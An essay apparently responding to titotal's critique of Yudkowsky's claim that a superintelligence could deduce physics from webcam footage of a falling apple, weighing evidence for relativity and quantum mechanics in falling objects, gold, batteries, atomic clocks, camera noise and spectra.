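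The conclusion still holds, because the apples would approach each other by only a few trillionths of a metre during a one-metre fall. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, nearly ten billion times the attraction. The air's effect also isn't purely random, because two apples side by side change the flow between them, which could draw them together slightly in every video. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Mercury's small extra drift is easier to detect because it accumulates with every orbit, and after a century it has moved the planet's closest point to the Sun by roughly 10,000 kilometres.

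Still, titotal overstates what the two apples show. If neither moves sideways by more than a millimetre during the fall, the gravitational constant G must be below about 0.02 in SI units. The true value is hundreds of millions of times smaller. The footage therefore rules out strong attraction between apples but doesn't change the relative odds of weak attraction and no attraction.

A bent blade of grass is no more informative than a falling object. How far the blade droops depends on its weight divided by its stiffness, so it would droop just as far if gravity and the stiffness both doubled. Titotal points out that the stiffness comes from the plant's internal structure, which a webcam cannot capture.

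### Curved spacetime without a speed limit

The spaceship works as an alternative because objects of every material fall in the same way under gravity. They would also appear to do so inside an accelerating ship, where the floor rises to meet them. Einstein took this resemblance as a clue to the nature of gravity. If an object's path depends only on its starting position and velocity, and not on what it is made of, gravity may be a property of space and time. Seeing different objects fall together is a hint of this, provided that air drag has little effect.

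But the hint fits Newton's theory as well. After Einstein finished general relativity, the mathematician Élie Cartan used the same principle to rewrite Newtonian gravity as geometry, as *Newton-Cartan Gravity in Noninertial Reference Frames* (2014) explains. Near the ground the gravitational potential φ is gh, and Newton's law for a falling object is

d²x/dt² = −∂φ/∂x

Moving the right-hand side across gives

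d²x/dt² + Γ = 0, with Γ = ∂φ/∂x

This has the form of the equation for a geodesic, the straightest possible path through a curved spacetime, where Γ describes how the meaning of "straight" changes from place to place. Read this way, the apple is following a geodesic and no force acts on it. A theorem in *Classical General Relativity* shows that for any Newtonian gravitational field, exactly one geometry compatible with Newtonian time and space makes the paths of falling objects geodesics. In this version of Newton's theory, matter also curves spacetime, which people once regarded as special to Einstein's theory.

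In Newton–Cartan theory, unlike general relativity, all clocks agree on how much time has passed between two events, and nothing limits how fast an influence can travel. *Newtownian Relativity, Gravity, and Cosmology* describes how replacing the Newtonian rule for comparing moving observers with the relativistic one brings Cartan's theory close to general relativity. The falling apple supplies only the geometry, not the relativistic rule. Quantum field theory offers another route to general relativity, through a massless particle of spin 2, but it also assumes relativity from the start.

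The falling apple barely shows even the curvature of spacetime. *Non-relativistic Geometry and the Equivalence Principle* (2021) notes that a uniform gravitational field corresponds to flat spacetime in general relativity. The same is true in Newton–Cartan theory. Curvature appears only where gravity varies from place to place, and over a one-metre fall this variation produces the shift of 5 × 10⁻⁸ metres.

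*Gravity between Newton and Einstein* (Hansen, Hartong and Obers, 2019) makes the problem harder. It extends Newtonian gravity so that clocks run at different rates in different places, but keeps a Newtonian structure with no light-speed limit. The resulting theory reproduces Mercury's orbit, the bending of starlight and the effect of gravity on clocks, the three tests Einstein proposed for general relativity. Wolf and colleagues stress that its predictions for these tests are identical to Einstein's, without any adjustment of constants. On their account, only gravitational waves, which the American observatory LIGO first detected in 2015, gave evidence for Einstein's theory over this one.

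This is a good reason not to treat Mercury's orbit as proof of every part of general relativity. It matters less in practice, because Hansen and colleagues derived their theory by expanding Einstein's equations in powers of 1/c². Someone without those equations would be unlikely to think of the theory, and anyone who knew electromagnetism would have strong reasons to believe in a universal speed limit anyway.

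### Relativity in magnets, gold and car batteries

Ordinary matter contains much better evidence for that speed limit than the apple's motion does, and the most familiar example is magnetism. Electrons in a household wire drift at roughly a tenth of a millimetre per second, so (v/c)² is about 10⁻²⁵. The magnetic force between two wires is weaker than the electric force between their moving electrons by about this factor. We can feel it only because the wires' positive charges cancel the electric force almost perfectly. In 1856 Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch compared electric and magnetic forces and obtained a speed of about 3.1 × 10⁸ metres per second, close to that of light. They needed calibrated instruments and a known quantity of charge, but no fast-moving objects.

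Heavy atoms show relativity more directly, because their innermost electrons move very fast. In gold, which has 79 protons, these electrons move at about 79/137 of the speed of light, so (v/c)² is about 0.33. Relativity pulls in gold's outermost electron shell, called 6s, and lowers its energy. It also raises the energy of the 5d shell, according to *Theories of phosphorescence in organo-transition metal complexes* (2015). This narrows the gap between the two shells, so gold absorbs blue light and looks yellow. According to *Relativistic full-potential multiple scattering theory* (2017), the effects in silver are small by comparison, so silver reflects every visible colour.

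Physicists have tested this explanation by calculating gold's properties with and without relativity. In *Linear optical properties of solids within the full-potential linearized augmented planewave method*, including relativity shifts an absorption peak down by 2 eV, more than the width of the visible spectrum. *Optical properties of Ag, Au, and Cu from first principles* (2026) finds that one relativistic effect, the coupling between an electron's spin and its orbit, is essential for correctly calculating where gold's absorption starts.

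A car's lead-acid battery gets most of its voltage from relativity. Ahuja, Blomqvist and colleagues (2010), in *Relativity and the lead-acid battery*, calculated the voltage in four ways, each with and without relativity. The relativistic calculations gave an average of 2.13 volts per cell, close to the measured 2.11, while the non-relativistic ones gave only 0.39. Without relativity, a six-cell car battery would supply a little over 2 volts instead of nearly 13. Most of the difference comes from lead dioxide, where relativity makes lead's outer electrons harder to remove. Tin sits directly above lead in the periodic table, but relativity affects it much less because it has 50 protons to lead's 82. In the calculations, lead without relativity behaves much like tin, which explains why there are no commercial tin-acid batteries.

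Ahuja and colleagues' calculations reproduce the measured voltage to within about 0.2 volts, and including relativity changes the result by 1.7 volts. By the δ²/(2σ²) rule, one reading from a cheap voltmeter would provide nearly 40 nats of evidence for relativity. The exact figure means little, because the errors in such calculations aren't really random, but one battery reading would clearly provide more evidence than watching an astronomical number of apples fall.

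To use that evidence, a reasoner has to know that the battery contains lead, that lead atoms have 82 protons, and how to calculate the voltage from quantum mechanics. Gold requires the same kind of knowledge, and a webcam reduces its colour to three numbers per pixel, which brass or yellow paint could match. People knew for thousands of years that gold was yellow, but physicists connected the colour with relativity only in the twentieth century, when they already had both relativity and quantum theory.

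An ideal reasoner with a chemistry laboratory could plausibly infer the speed limit from heavy elements or magnets, notice that everything falls in the same way, and combine the two into something close to general relativity. This is the best case for Yudkowsky's view that existing observations contain more information than we extract from them. But the evidence comes from comparing identified materials under controlled conditions, and the apple's fall shows only that things fall.

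Titotal adds that the pictures in the reply were computer-generated. The programs that drew the apple and the grass contained neither theory of gravity, so a reasoner who argued that apples could not exist without relativity would have been wrong about the source of its own data. This is a fair reason for caution, but it applies to everything a reasoner sees, including photographs of stars, as much as to falling objects.

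### Clocks a millimetre apart

General relativity predicts that a clock runs faster the higher it is. For two clocks near the ground separated by a height h, the fractional difference in their rates is

δf / f = gh / c²

or 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁹ for each millimetre. This is the same quantity that appeared in the apple's error budget. *Teaching the Einsteinian gravity paradigm* (2017) points out that multiplying it by an object's rest energy, mc², gives mgh, the Newtonian potential energy. A 100-gram apple has a rest energy of 9 × 10¹⁵ joules, so a difference of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ over one metre gives the familiar one joule. On Einstein's account, then, the whole fall is a consequence of time running at different rates. But Newton's theory gives the same joule without any such difference, so only a clock can show which account is right.

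Bothwell, Kennedy and colleagues detected the difference inside a single cloud of atoms (*Resolving the gravitational redshift within a millimeter atomic sample*, 2021). They cooled about 100,000 strontium atoms to a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, held them in a vertical column about a millimetre tall, and used a laser and a camera to compare the atoms' frequencies at different heights. They made 14 measurements over ten days and found a fractional frequency change of 0.98 × 10⁻¹⁹ per millimetre, with an uncertainty of 0.23 × 10⁻¹⁹. Systematic effects nearly doubled the uncertainty from the 0.12 × 10⁻¹⁹ due to random error alone.

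The laser light has a wavelength of 698 nanometres, so each photon carries about 1.8 eV, no more than the photons entering a webcam. The experiment succeeds because light of this colour oscillates 4.3 × 10¹⁴ times a second and atoms can be used to count the oscillations. Over a height of one millimetre, the upper atoms gain one oscillation on the lower atoms about every six hours. Bothwell and colleagues also had to measure the distance each pixel of their camera covered, which they did by filming atoms in free fall. This worked because they already knew g, whereas Yudkowsky's reasoner would have to work out both g and the distance per pixel from the same film.

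Later work has made the effect almost routine. *A lab-based test of the gravitational redshift with a miniature clock network* (2022) describes a test at heights from millimetres to centimetres, in which the researchers hid the true result from themselves until they had finished the analysis. The deviation from general relativity was 0.13 ± 0.23 of the predicted effect. *Atomic clock frequency ratios with fractional uncertainty ≤ 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸* (2025) corrects for a height difference of 7.86 centimetres, which would otherwise change the result by 8.56 × 10⁻¹⁸. In *New atomic clock breaks record for world's most accurate*, McRae (2026) reports that a team in Singapore announced a lutetium clock in September 2026 with a systematic uncertainty of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Raising a clock by about a millimetre changes its rate by the same fraction.

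*Test of gravitational redshift by optical clocks at different latitudes* (Nosske, Vishwakarma and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most precise test on the ground, which compared clocks in Garching and Braunschweig through 940 kilometres of optical fibre. The Garching clock is about 400 metres higher, but it is also nearer the equator, where the Earth's rotation carries it faster and so makes it tick more slowly. This partly cancels the effect of height, so the gravitational part must be nearly three times as large as the total difference between the clocks' rates. The result agreed with general relativity to within its uncertainty of 4.6 parts in 100,000, about half that of the previous best test on the ground, at the Tokyo Skytree tower. The most precise test overall is still the one using clocks aboard Galileo satellites, with an uncertainty of 2.5 parts in 100,000.

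The model of the Earth's gravity that Nosske and colleagues used to calculate the prediction contributed more than half as much uncertainty as the clocks did. Better clocks will not reduce the uncertainty from the model.

### What would settle the matter

Over one metre of height, the Earth's pull weakens by 3 parts in ten million, while the apparent pull in a steadily accelerating spaceship weakens by only about 1 part in 10¹⁶, so a good gravimeter can easily tell a planet from a spaceship. Comparing clocks at different heights can then distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton–Cartan theory, which predicts that the clocks run at the same rate. Both measurements are necessary, because the rates of clocks at the top and bottom of an accelerating spaceship would also differ by a fraction gh/c².

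Hansen and colleagues' theory passes both tests, and ruling it out requires observing gravitational waves. Those observations would still leave two other theories, described by Wolf and colleagues, that replace curvature with different geometric properties of a flat spacetime. Their equations of motion are the same as Einstein's, so we could never distinguish the three theories by observing how matter and light move.

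An ordinary webcam could record the clock evidence by filming a screen that shows the running counts of two strontium clocks, one a metre above the other. The upper clock's count would gain one oscillation about every 21 seconds, so a minute of video would show a relativistic effect that would take 10²⁴ measurements to detect in the apple's fall. The reasoner would still have to work out that the numbers came from two clocks, one higher than the other.

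## Do video frames or ordinary matter show quantum mechanics?

Like relativity, quantum mechanics has no energy threshold, so a webcam's 2 eV light could in principle carry evidence of it. The apple's motion is a bad place to look, because at the end of a one-metre fall its quantum (de Broglie) wavelength, h/mv, is only 1.5 × 10⁻³³ metres. Here h is Planck's constant (2π times ħ).

To see the apple behave as a wave, an experimenter would have to send apples through a row of slits and look for interference, the pattern of bands made where waves reinforce or cancel each other. The distance from the slits to the pattern is roughly the slit spacing squared divided by the wavelength. Slits for apples would have to be at least 10 centimetres apart, so the pattern would appear at least 7 × 10³⁰ metres away, thousands of times the width of the observable universe.

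Quantum mechanics also prevents anyone from fixing the apple's starting position and velocity exactly. After falling for 0.45 seconds, an isolated apple released as precisely as the theory allows would have a spread in position of about √(ħt/m), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres. If the camera's errors are 0.1 millimetres, the reasoner would need about 10⁵¹ measurements to detect the extra scatter.

### Why large objects behave classically

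In quantum mechanics, an object can be in a superposition, a combination of two positions, and interference is the evidence for it. Air and light make this interference unobservable through a process called decoherence. An air molecule that bounces off the object leaves in a slightly different direction depending on where the object was, so the molecule carries a record of the position. The interference then survives only in the joint state of the object and the molecule, and nobody can gather up all the molecules to observe it.

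In *Apparent wave function collapse caused by scattering* (1993), Tegmark calculated how far apart two positions can be before the surroundings destroy the interference between them.

| Surroundings | Free electron | Dust grain, 10 micrometres | Bowling ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air at room temperature | 10⁻⁶ m | 10⁻¹⁷ m | 10⁻²¹ m |
| Laboratory vacuum | 10⁷ m | 10⁻¹³ m | 10⁻¹⁸ m |
| Sunlight | 10⁹ m | 10⁻¹² m | 10⁻¹⁷ m |

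An apple is more like the bowling ball. Even in a perfect vacuum, the light that makes it visible would hide its quantum behaviour, and Tegmark points out that nobody can observe an object without letting it interact with something. Decoherence explains why a film of large objects looks classical. The objects still obey quantum mechanics, though, and decoherence doesn't settle the long dispute over why an observer sees only one outcome.

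Experimenters can hold off decoherence in surprisingly large objects. In *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025) sent sodium particles about 8 nanometres across, each containing more than 7,000 atoms, through three gratings made of ultraviolet laser light, almost a metre apart in a very high vacuum. The particles' wavelengths were 10 to 22 femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), about 10¹⁹ times longer than the apple's.

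Pedalino and colleagues saw bands, but particles on classical paths can also cast striped shadows through a series of gratings. They therefore had to vary the laser power of the middle grating and show that the contrast of the bands followed the quantum prediction and not the classical one. With particles a few times heavier, the bands were much clearer, but both theories predicted the same contrast, so those data could not be used to distinguish between them.

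### Planck's constant in ordinary air

Planck's constant appears directly in the low-energy theory. Its effects do not fade at low energy as the top quark's do, because it is not a heavy mass. Laughlin and Pines write down a single quantum equation that describes air, water, rocks, fire and people. Its only inputs are ħ, the charge and mass of the electron, and the charges and masses of the atomic nuclei.

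The heat capacity of air is a good example. In classical physics, heat spreads evenly over all the independent ways a molecule can store energy, a rule called equipartition. A molecule of two atoms has seven such ways: three for movement through space, two for rotation and two for vibration. A mole of such a gas should therefore absorb 7R/2 of energy per degree of warming, where R is the gas constant. The measured value is about 5R/2, as if the molecules did not vibrate. According to *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (Montambaux, 2026), this discrepancy was one of the two great unsolved problems that Kelvin described in a famous lecture in April 1900. Kelvin didn't mention thermal radiation in the lecture, although people often say that it was the problem he described.

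In quantum mechanics, a vibration can take up energy only in fixed amounts. For nitrogen the smallest amount is about 0.29 eV, more than eleven times the typical thermal energy at room temperature, so hardly any molecules vibrate.

The speed of sound depends on the same heat capacity. At 20°C it is 343 metres per second, but it would be 329 if air molecules vibrated as classical physics requires. In footage of someone hammering a kilometre away, this would change the delay between the blow and its sound by nearly four frames at 30 frames a second. But a reasoner could use this only if it knew the distance, the temperature, the wind, the mass of the molecules and the fact that each has two atoms. If it didn't know the number of atoms, it would just record 343 metres per second as a property of air.

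### Sunlight at 5,772 kelvin

Sunlight contradicts classical physics by a much larger factor. If equipartition also held for light, a hot body would emit radiation with an energy per unit frequency proportional to

ν²kT

where ν is the frequency, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. Planck's law replaces kT with hν/(e^x − 1), where x = hν/kT. The classical formula therefore overstates the light by a factor of

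(e^x − 1) / x

At low frequencies, x is small and the factor is close to one. The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) gives the Sun's effective surface temperature as 5,772 kelvin. At that temperature, x is 4.98 and the factor is 29 for blue-green light of 500 nanometres.

| Wavelength | Classical prediction divided by Planck's |
|---|---|
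| 450 nm (blue) | 46 |
| 500 nm (blue-green) | 29 |
| 550 nm (green) | 20 |
| 650 nm (red) | 12 |

The classical formula also gets the colour wrong. Per unit of frequency, it predicts 2.1 times as much light at 450 nanometres as at 650. Planck's law gives 0.54 times as much, so the classical ratio is about 3.9 times too high. The Sun isn't a perfect thermal emitter, but its departures from Planck's law at these wavelengths are far too small to explain the discrepancy. Anyone who knows the Sun's temperature can therefore refute classical physics by measuring sunlight with a calibrated spectrometer.

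### What three colour channels leave out

A webcam is not a calibrated spectrometer. The number it records for one colour channel at one pixel is a sum over all wavelengths of

(light from the source) × (share the surface reflects) × (sensitivity of the channel)

Each of these is an unknown function of wavelength, and the camera returns only three numbers, for red, green and blue. The 2016 image-processing paper *Improving Color Constancy by Discounting the Variation of Camera Spectral Sensitivity* calls recovering the light source from image values alone an ill-posed problem, meaning the data do not determine the answer without extra assumptions.

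*Improving Color Constancy by Discounting the Variation of Camera Spectral Sensitivity* (2016) adds that most methods for estimating the light source work only for a particular camera, because each model's sensitivities shift colours differently. *Separated-Spectral-Distribution Estimation Based on Bayesian Inference with Single RGB Camera* (2021) states that laboratories generally need a single-wavelength light source and a spectrophotometer to measure reflectance or sensitivity separately. Its own method uses an ordinary camera but requires a photograph of a chart of standard colours.

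The camera then adjusts the white balance, multiplying each channel by a gain so that white objects look white. The sunlight test fails at this step because, with one unknown gain per channel, any formula can match the three numbers. For example, the classical formula predicts 3.9 times too much blue relative to red, but a reasoner can make it fit by supposing that the blue gain is 3.9 times lower than it really is.

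Titotal also objects that even a reasoner who could undo the camera's filters would not know the temperature of the source. Without the temperature, the reasoner could not find h/k, because the spectrum gives only the combination h/kT. But a full spectrum would still contradict the classical formula, which has the same shape at every temperature.

The same fact suggests a test with a webcam. If the classical formula were true, a cooling object would get dimmer without changing colour, and the ratios between the three colour channels would stay fixed whatever the filters and gains were. Under Planck's law, when a lamp filament cools from 2,800 to 2,000 kelvin, its light at 450 nanometres falls by a factor about four times larger than its light at 650 nanometres does. A video of a bulb on a dimmer switch would easily record this difference if the camera's automatic adjustments were turned off.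 The video would refute the classical law of radiation for a reasoner that already had that law and knew the filament was glowing because it was hot.

### Noise in the pixels

Random variation between pixels is the most promising quantum evidence in the apple video itself. Light frees electrons in the camera's sensor, and the sensor counts the charge. If electrons arrive independently with an average of n per exposure, the count varies by about √n. Suppose the camera records ζ units of brightness for each electron. The mean reading is then ζn and the variance is ζ²n, so

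variance / mean = ζ

Plotting variance against brightness gives a straight line whose slope is the number of brightness units that one electron contributes. If charge were a continuous fluid, there would be no reason for such a line. Ten thousand pixels of equal brightness give the variance to within about 1.4 per cent, so three unprocessed frames of a still scene could be enough. Yudkowsky's intuition is right on this point, because the seemingly useless noise contains information about the microscopic world.

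In *Quantum random number generation on a mobile phone*, Sanguinetti, Martin and colleagues (2014) used this noise to generate random numbers. They lit the camera of a Nokia N9 phone evenly with an LED and took the raw values of the green pixels. At an average of 410 electrons per pixel, the random variation was about 20 electrons, while the electronics added only 3.3. After processing to remove any bias, the output passed the standard tests of randomness.

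But a straight line shows only that charge comes in lumps and that the lumps arrive at random. The light could still be a classical wave. In the semiclassical theory, a smooth wave of intensity I gives the detector a probability, proportional to I, of releasing an electron in each short interval. The counts then follow exactly the same statistics. *Unified Theory of Ghost Imaging with Gaussian-State Light* (2007) explains that the quantum theory treats the noise as a property of the light, while the semiclassical theory attributes it to the electron's fixed charge, yet both make identical numerical predictions for a broad class of light that includes sunlight and ordinary laser beams. Sanguinetti and colleagues describe the noise as a property of the light. Experiments with special light sources support that description, but their own LED data fit either theory.

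The semiclassical theory, which combines classical light with quantum atoms, was for a long time a serious rival to the quantum theory of light. In *Physics Today*, Scully and Sargent described a range of processes that the semiclassical theory explains quantitatively, and reserved the quantum theory of light for effects such as spontaneous emission. *Between equilibrium and fluctuation* (2026) says that physicists kept developing semiclassical theories until the 1970s.

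### How to rule out a classical wave

Deciding between the theories takes two detectors and a half-silvered mirror that sends half the light to each. Define α as the probability that both detectors fire together, divided by the product of their separate probabilities. For a classical wave, both detectors see the same rises and falls in intensity, which gives

α = ⟨I²⟩ / ⟨I⟩²

where the angle brackets mean an average. The variance of the intensity, ⟨I²⟩ − ⟨I⟩², cannot be negative, so α is at least one. A single photon can reach only one detector, which makes α zero.

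Kimble, Dagenais and Mandel found that light from sodium atoms violates the classical rule (*Photon Antibunching in Resonance Fluorescence*, 1977). An atom that has just emitted a photon must absorb energy again before it can emit another, so its photons tend to arrive separately, an effect called antibunching that no classical wave can produce.

Student laboratories can now run the test. Nguyen and Khan (2022), in *Testing The Existence of Single Photons*, shone a violet laser into a crystal that occasionally turns one photon into two. When they detected one photon of a pair, they knew the other was on its way to the mirror. After ten minutes of counting, they measured α as 0.019 ± 0.012, about 80 standard deviations below the classical limit. Dimming a lamp or a laser would not have worked, because laser light gives an α of one however faint it is.

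A webcam could not do this even with suitable light. Nguyen and Khan counted two detections as simultaneous if they fell within 10 nanoseconds of each other, and a single webcam exposure can last three million times longer.

### What the camera does to the noise

Noise variance is linear in brightness only in the sensor's raw output. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) follows the noise through the later stages of a digital camera. Each sensor pixel measures one colour, so the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, which makes the noise in nearby pixels correlated. White balance then amplifies the noise, gamma correction changes how it depends on brightness, and JPEG compression reduces it. *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (2022) adds that sharpening and clipping introduce new noise.

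Gamma correction does the most damage to the argument. It typically raises the brightness u to a power of about 1/2.2, to suit screens and human eyes. The raw noise grows as the square root of u. After the correction, it varies as

u^(1/2.2 − 1) × u^(1/2) ≈ u^(−0.05)

which is almost constant. A patch 16 times brighter than another has four times the noise in the raw data, but about 12 per cent less noise in the finished picture. The reasoner could explain this as random lumps of charge followed by gamma correction, or more simply as a camera that adds the same noise everywhere. Webcams usually also smooth out noise and compress the video heavily, since random detail takes up a lot of space and viewers don't want it. Most of the quantum evidence in the apple video therefore disappears before the file reaches the reasoner.

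### Solid apples and refrigerator magnets

The existence of the apple is harder to delete. In classical physics, an electron circling a proton radiates energy and spirals inwards, and a hydrogen atom would collapse in about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds. Quantum mechanics prevents this because confining an electron to a smaller space gives it more kinetic energy. With the radius r in nanometres, the energy of the atom in electronvolts is roughly

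E(r) = 0.0381/r² − 1.44/r

The first term is the energy needed to confine the electron and is proportional to ħ². The second is the energy of the electric attraction. The first term is larger at small r, and the total is lowest at 0.053 nanometres, where it equals −13.6 eV. If ħ were zero, the total would have no minimum and the electron would fall into the nucleus. The stability of large pieces of matter also depends on the rule that two electrons cannot share a state, as Freeman Dyson and Andrew Lenard proved in the 1960s.

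Magnets are just as hard for classical physics to explain. Niels Bohr in 1911 and Hendrika van Leeuwen in 1919 independently proved that a classical collection of moving charges in thermal equilibrium has no magnetisation at all. The proof is short:

1. In equilibrium, the probability of a state depends only on its energy.
2. A magnetic field enters the energy of a charge q only through the term (p − qA)²/2m, where p is the momentum and A is a quantity that describes the field.
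3. To find any thermal property, add up the probabilities over all possible values of p.
4. Replacing p − qA with a new variable removes A from the sum without changing the result, because the sum runs over every momentum anyway.

The total is then the same with or without the field, so the material cannot respond to it. Physically, this is because a magnetic force acts at right angles to a charge's motion and so never changes its energy.

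The theorem doesn't apply if electrons are assumed to be tiny permanent magnets, which they are. However, the magnetic forces between neighbouring atoms in iron are too weak to keep the atoms aligned against heat above about one kelvin. Iron stays magnetic up to 1,043 kelvin because of a quantum effect that combines electric repulsion with the rule against shared states, so a refrigerator magnet is good evidence against classical physics.

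However, both arguments assume that matter consists of moving charges. Someone who thinks an apple is continuous solid stuff has nothing to explain, because such stuff has no electrons to spiral inwards. Physics World's *Max Planck* recounts that in 1882 even Planck expected science to give up atoms in favour of continuous matter. André-Marie Ampère had explained magnets in the 1820s with electric currents that circulate for ever inside their particles, and nobody then could show that such currents were impossible. Anyone could observe solid objects and magnets, but nobody knew that they contradicted classical physics until the electron and the nucleus were discovered.

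### Reading a spectrum from a photograph

Forum readers of titotal's essay debated whether the light in the picture could reveal quantum mechanics. One said that a superintelligence could discover quantum theory as humans did, through the "ultraviolet catastrophe", the infinite total energy that the classical formula predicts across all frequencies. This reader argued that it would only need to see into the ultraviolet, as bees do, for the edges of the grass to look wrong. Another suggested that the light on the apple might reveal the thermal spectrum of the Sun or a bulb, and perhaps the dark lines where hydrogen absorbs particular wavelengths. Sceptics answered that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from a pixel's three colour values, and that ordinary cameras don't pick up spectral lines by accident.

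The sceptics have the stronger argument. The strongest hydrogen line in visible sunlight removes about as much light as a band 0.4 nanometres wide, while a camera's red filter covers about 100 nanometres. The line therefore dims the red channel by about 0.4 per cent, or one level in 256, which looks exactly like slightly weaker light. The classical formula already fails by a factor of 29 in the visible range, so ultraviolet vision is not necessary.

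The history is wrong too. Physics World calls it a myth that the ultraviolet catastrophe led to quantum theory. Wilhelm Wien's 1896 formula already fitted the data well at high frequencies, and for sunlight at 500 nanometres it differs from Planck's law by only 0.7 per cent. It failed in the infrared, where at 50 micrometres and 1,500 kelvin it gives less than a fifth of the correct amount of radiation. Montambaux describes how Planck learned of the new infrared measurements over a Sunday meal on 7 October 1900 and presented the correct law twelve days later. Planck was already an expert on the problem, but he still needed measurements in a range where Wien's formula failed.

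Spectral lines would be excellent evidence if the camera could separate them. The red and blue-green lines of hydrogen have wavelengths of 656.3 and 486.1 nanometres, a ratio of 27 to 20. Johann Balmer found the pattern behind such ratios in 1885:

1/λ ∝ 1/4 − 1/n², with n = 3, 4, 5, …

A ratio has no units, so the reasoner wouldn't need to know the length of a metre, but it would still need the theory. Physicists had Balmer's formula for 28 years before Bohr explained it. Laughlin and Pines ask whether anyone would have discovered quantum mechanics without the hydrogen atom. Methane obeys the same laws, but its spectrum is far too complicated to suggest them.

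### Exact constants from imperfect samples

Some quantum measurements use large, imperfect pieces of material rather than simple atoms. Laughlin and Pines point out that these experiments give certain combinations of fundamental constants with extraordinary accuracy. In a thin layer of semiconductor, at very low temperature and in a strong magnetic field, the sideways electrical conductance rises in steps, with plateaus at multiples of e²/h, where e is the electron's charge. The magnetic flux through a superconducting ring comes in units of h/2e.

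The two results together give both constants:

| Quantity | Measured value |
|---|---|
| a = h/2e | 2.068 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers |
| b = e²/h | 3.874 × 10⁻⁵ siemens |
| e = 2ab | 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs |
| h = 4a²b | 6.626 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds |

The size and shape of the sample don't matter, nor do moderate amounts of dirt. Laughlin and Pines attribute this to general organising principles, the same kind that make a protectorate insensitive to its microscopic details. Such insensitivity usually hides the underlying physics, but here it keeps the sample's details from affecting the result, which therefore reveals h. Laughlin and Pines also claim that nobody could deduce these exact values from the microscopic equation. That is disputable, since Laughlin had derived the conductance steps from a general symmetry argument in 1981, although the experiment came first.

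The thermal energy per particle at one kelvin is about 10⁻⁴ eV, roughly 1/20,000 of the energy of a photon entering a webcam. These quantum effects become easier to see at lower energies, unlike the effects of heavy particles, which become harder to see.

### Footage and apparatus that would be enough

The barrier to finding quantum mechanics is therefore choosing what to measure. None of the experiments below needs more than about 13 eV per particle, roughly a ten-billionth of a top quark's rest energy, and a webcam could film all their results.

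| Footage or apparatus | What it would show | What the reasoner must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frames of an evenly lit wall at several brightnesses | Charge arrives in random lumps | That the camera has not processed the values |
| A lamp filament cooling, with fixed camera settings | The classical law of thermal radiation is wrong | Classical physics of heat and light |
| A hydrogen lamp seen through a diffraction grating | Wavelengths in the ratio 27 to 20 | That the lines come from a simple atom |
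| LEDs of several colours and a voltmeter | An estimate of h | The speed of light and the charge of the electron |
| A photon-pair source, a half-silvered mirror and fast detectors | Light is not a classical wave | How the source and detectors work |
| A superconducting ring and a cold semiconductor in a magnetic field | Precise values of h and e | How to identify the steps |

The grating can be a compact disc, whose closely spaced tracks spread the two hydrogen lines about six degrees apart, or some 200 pixels on a typical webcam. The LED experiment is a common school exercise. An LED begins to glow at roughly the voltage that gives one electron enough energy to make one photon, so the voltage times the wavelength is close to hc/e. The voltage is about 1.9 volts for red light at 650 nanometres and 2.7 volts for blue at 460. The estimate of h is rough, but a reasoner could learn more about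 quantum mechanics from a few minutes of this footage than from any amount of footage of falling apples.

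## Can low-energy measurements reveal unknown particles?

Physicists have several times detected a heavy particle's influence at energies well below its mass. Such effects are suppressed by powers of E/M, the ratio of the measurement's energy to the particle's mass, whatever instrument is used. But a suppressed effect can still be visible when no larger effect obscures it.

### Beta decay

In beta decay, a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. The weak force causes this through a particle called the W boson. The electric and strong forces cannot cause it, because neither can change one kind of quark into another. The W boson has a mass of 8.0 × 10¹⁰ eV, about 100,000 times the energy the decay releases.

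Enrico Fermi described beta decay in 1934, half a century before anyone produced a W. He treated it as a contact force whose strength, the Fermi constant G_F, has to come from experiment. In the modern theory, each end of the W exchange contributes a factor g/(2√2), where g is the strength of the W's coupling. The exchange as a whole gives

(g²/8) / (M_W² − p²)

and the momentum p is negligible here. Fermi's theory has G_F/√2 in the same place, so

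G_F/√2 = g² / (8M_W²)

The measured value of G_F is 1.166 × 10⁻²³ eV⁻². The corresponding energy, v = 1/√(√2 G_F), is 2.46 × 10¹¹ eV, or 246 GeV. In the Standard Model, v is the strength of the Higgs field in empty space, and M_W equals gv/2.

A process that releases 10⁶ eV would typically take ħ/E, or 7 × 10⁻²² seconds. The weak force reduces the rate by a factor of roughly (E/v)⁴, or 3 × 10⁻²², which lengthens the time to a couple of seconds. Numerical factors increase it further, to the neutron's lifetime of about 15 minutes. That is extremely slow for a nuclear process, but a Geiger counter can still detect the decay because no faster process causes it. In the hydrogen atom, by contrast, electric attraction almost completely hides the weak force.

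Decay rates alone give only the ratio of the W's coupling to its mass, g/M_W, so they do not determine the mass itself. According to *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon* (Hertzog and Hoferichter, 2025), experimenters have measured the lifetime of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, to one part in a million, which fixes G_F to half a part in a million. The momentum term in the W exchange speeds up the muon's decay by (3/5)(m_μ/M_W)², also about one part in a million, but a slightly larger G_F would have the same effect on the lifetime. The measured ratio would fit a mass of 1.2 × 10¹⁰ eV if the coupling were 0.1, or 3.7 × 10¹¹ eV if it were 3.

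Low-energy measurements can still set an upper limit on the energy at which new physics must appear. The effect of a contact force grows with energy, which Georgi describes as a signal that new physics is close. If Fermi's formula held at all energies, the probability of some collisions would exceed 100 per cent at around 6 × 10¹¹ eV, so something new had to appear below that. To predict the mass of the W particle, physicists needed a theory that linked the weak and electric forces, and neutrino experiments in the 1970s to measure how the two mix. They predicted about 8 × 10¹⁰ eV, and CERN found the W at about that mass in 1983.

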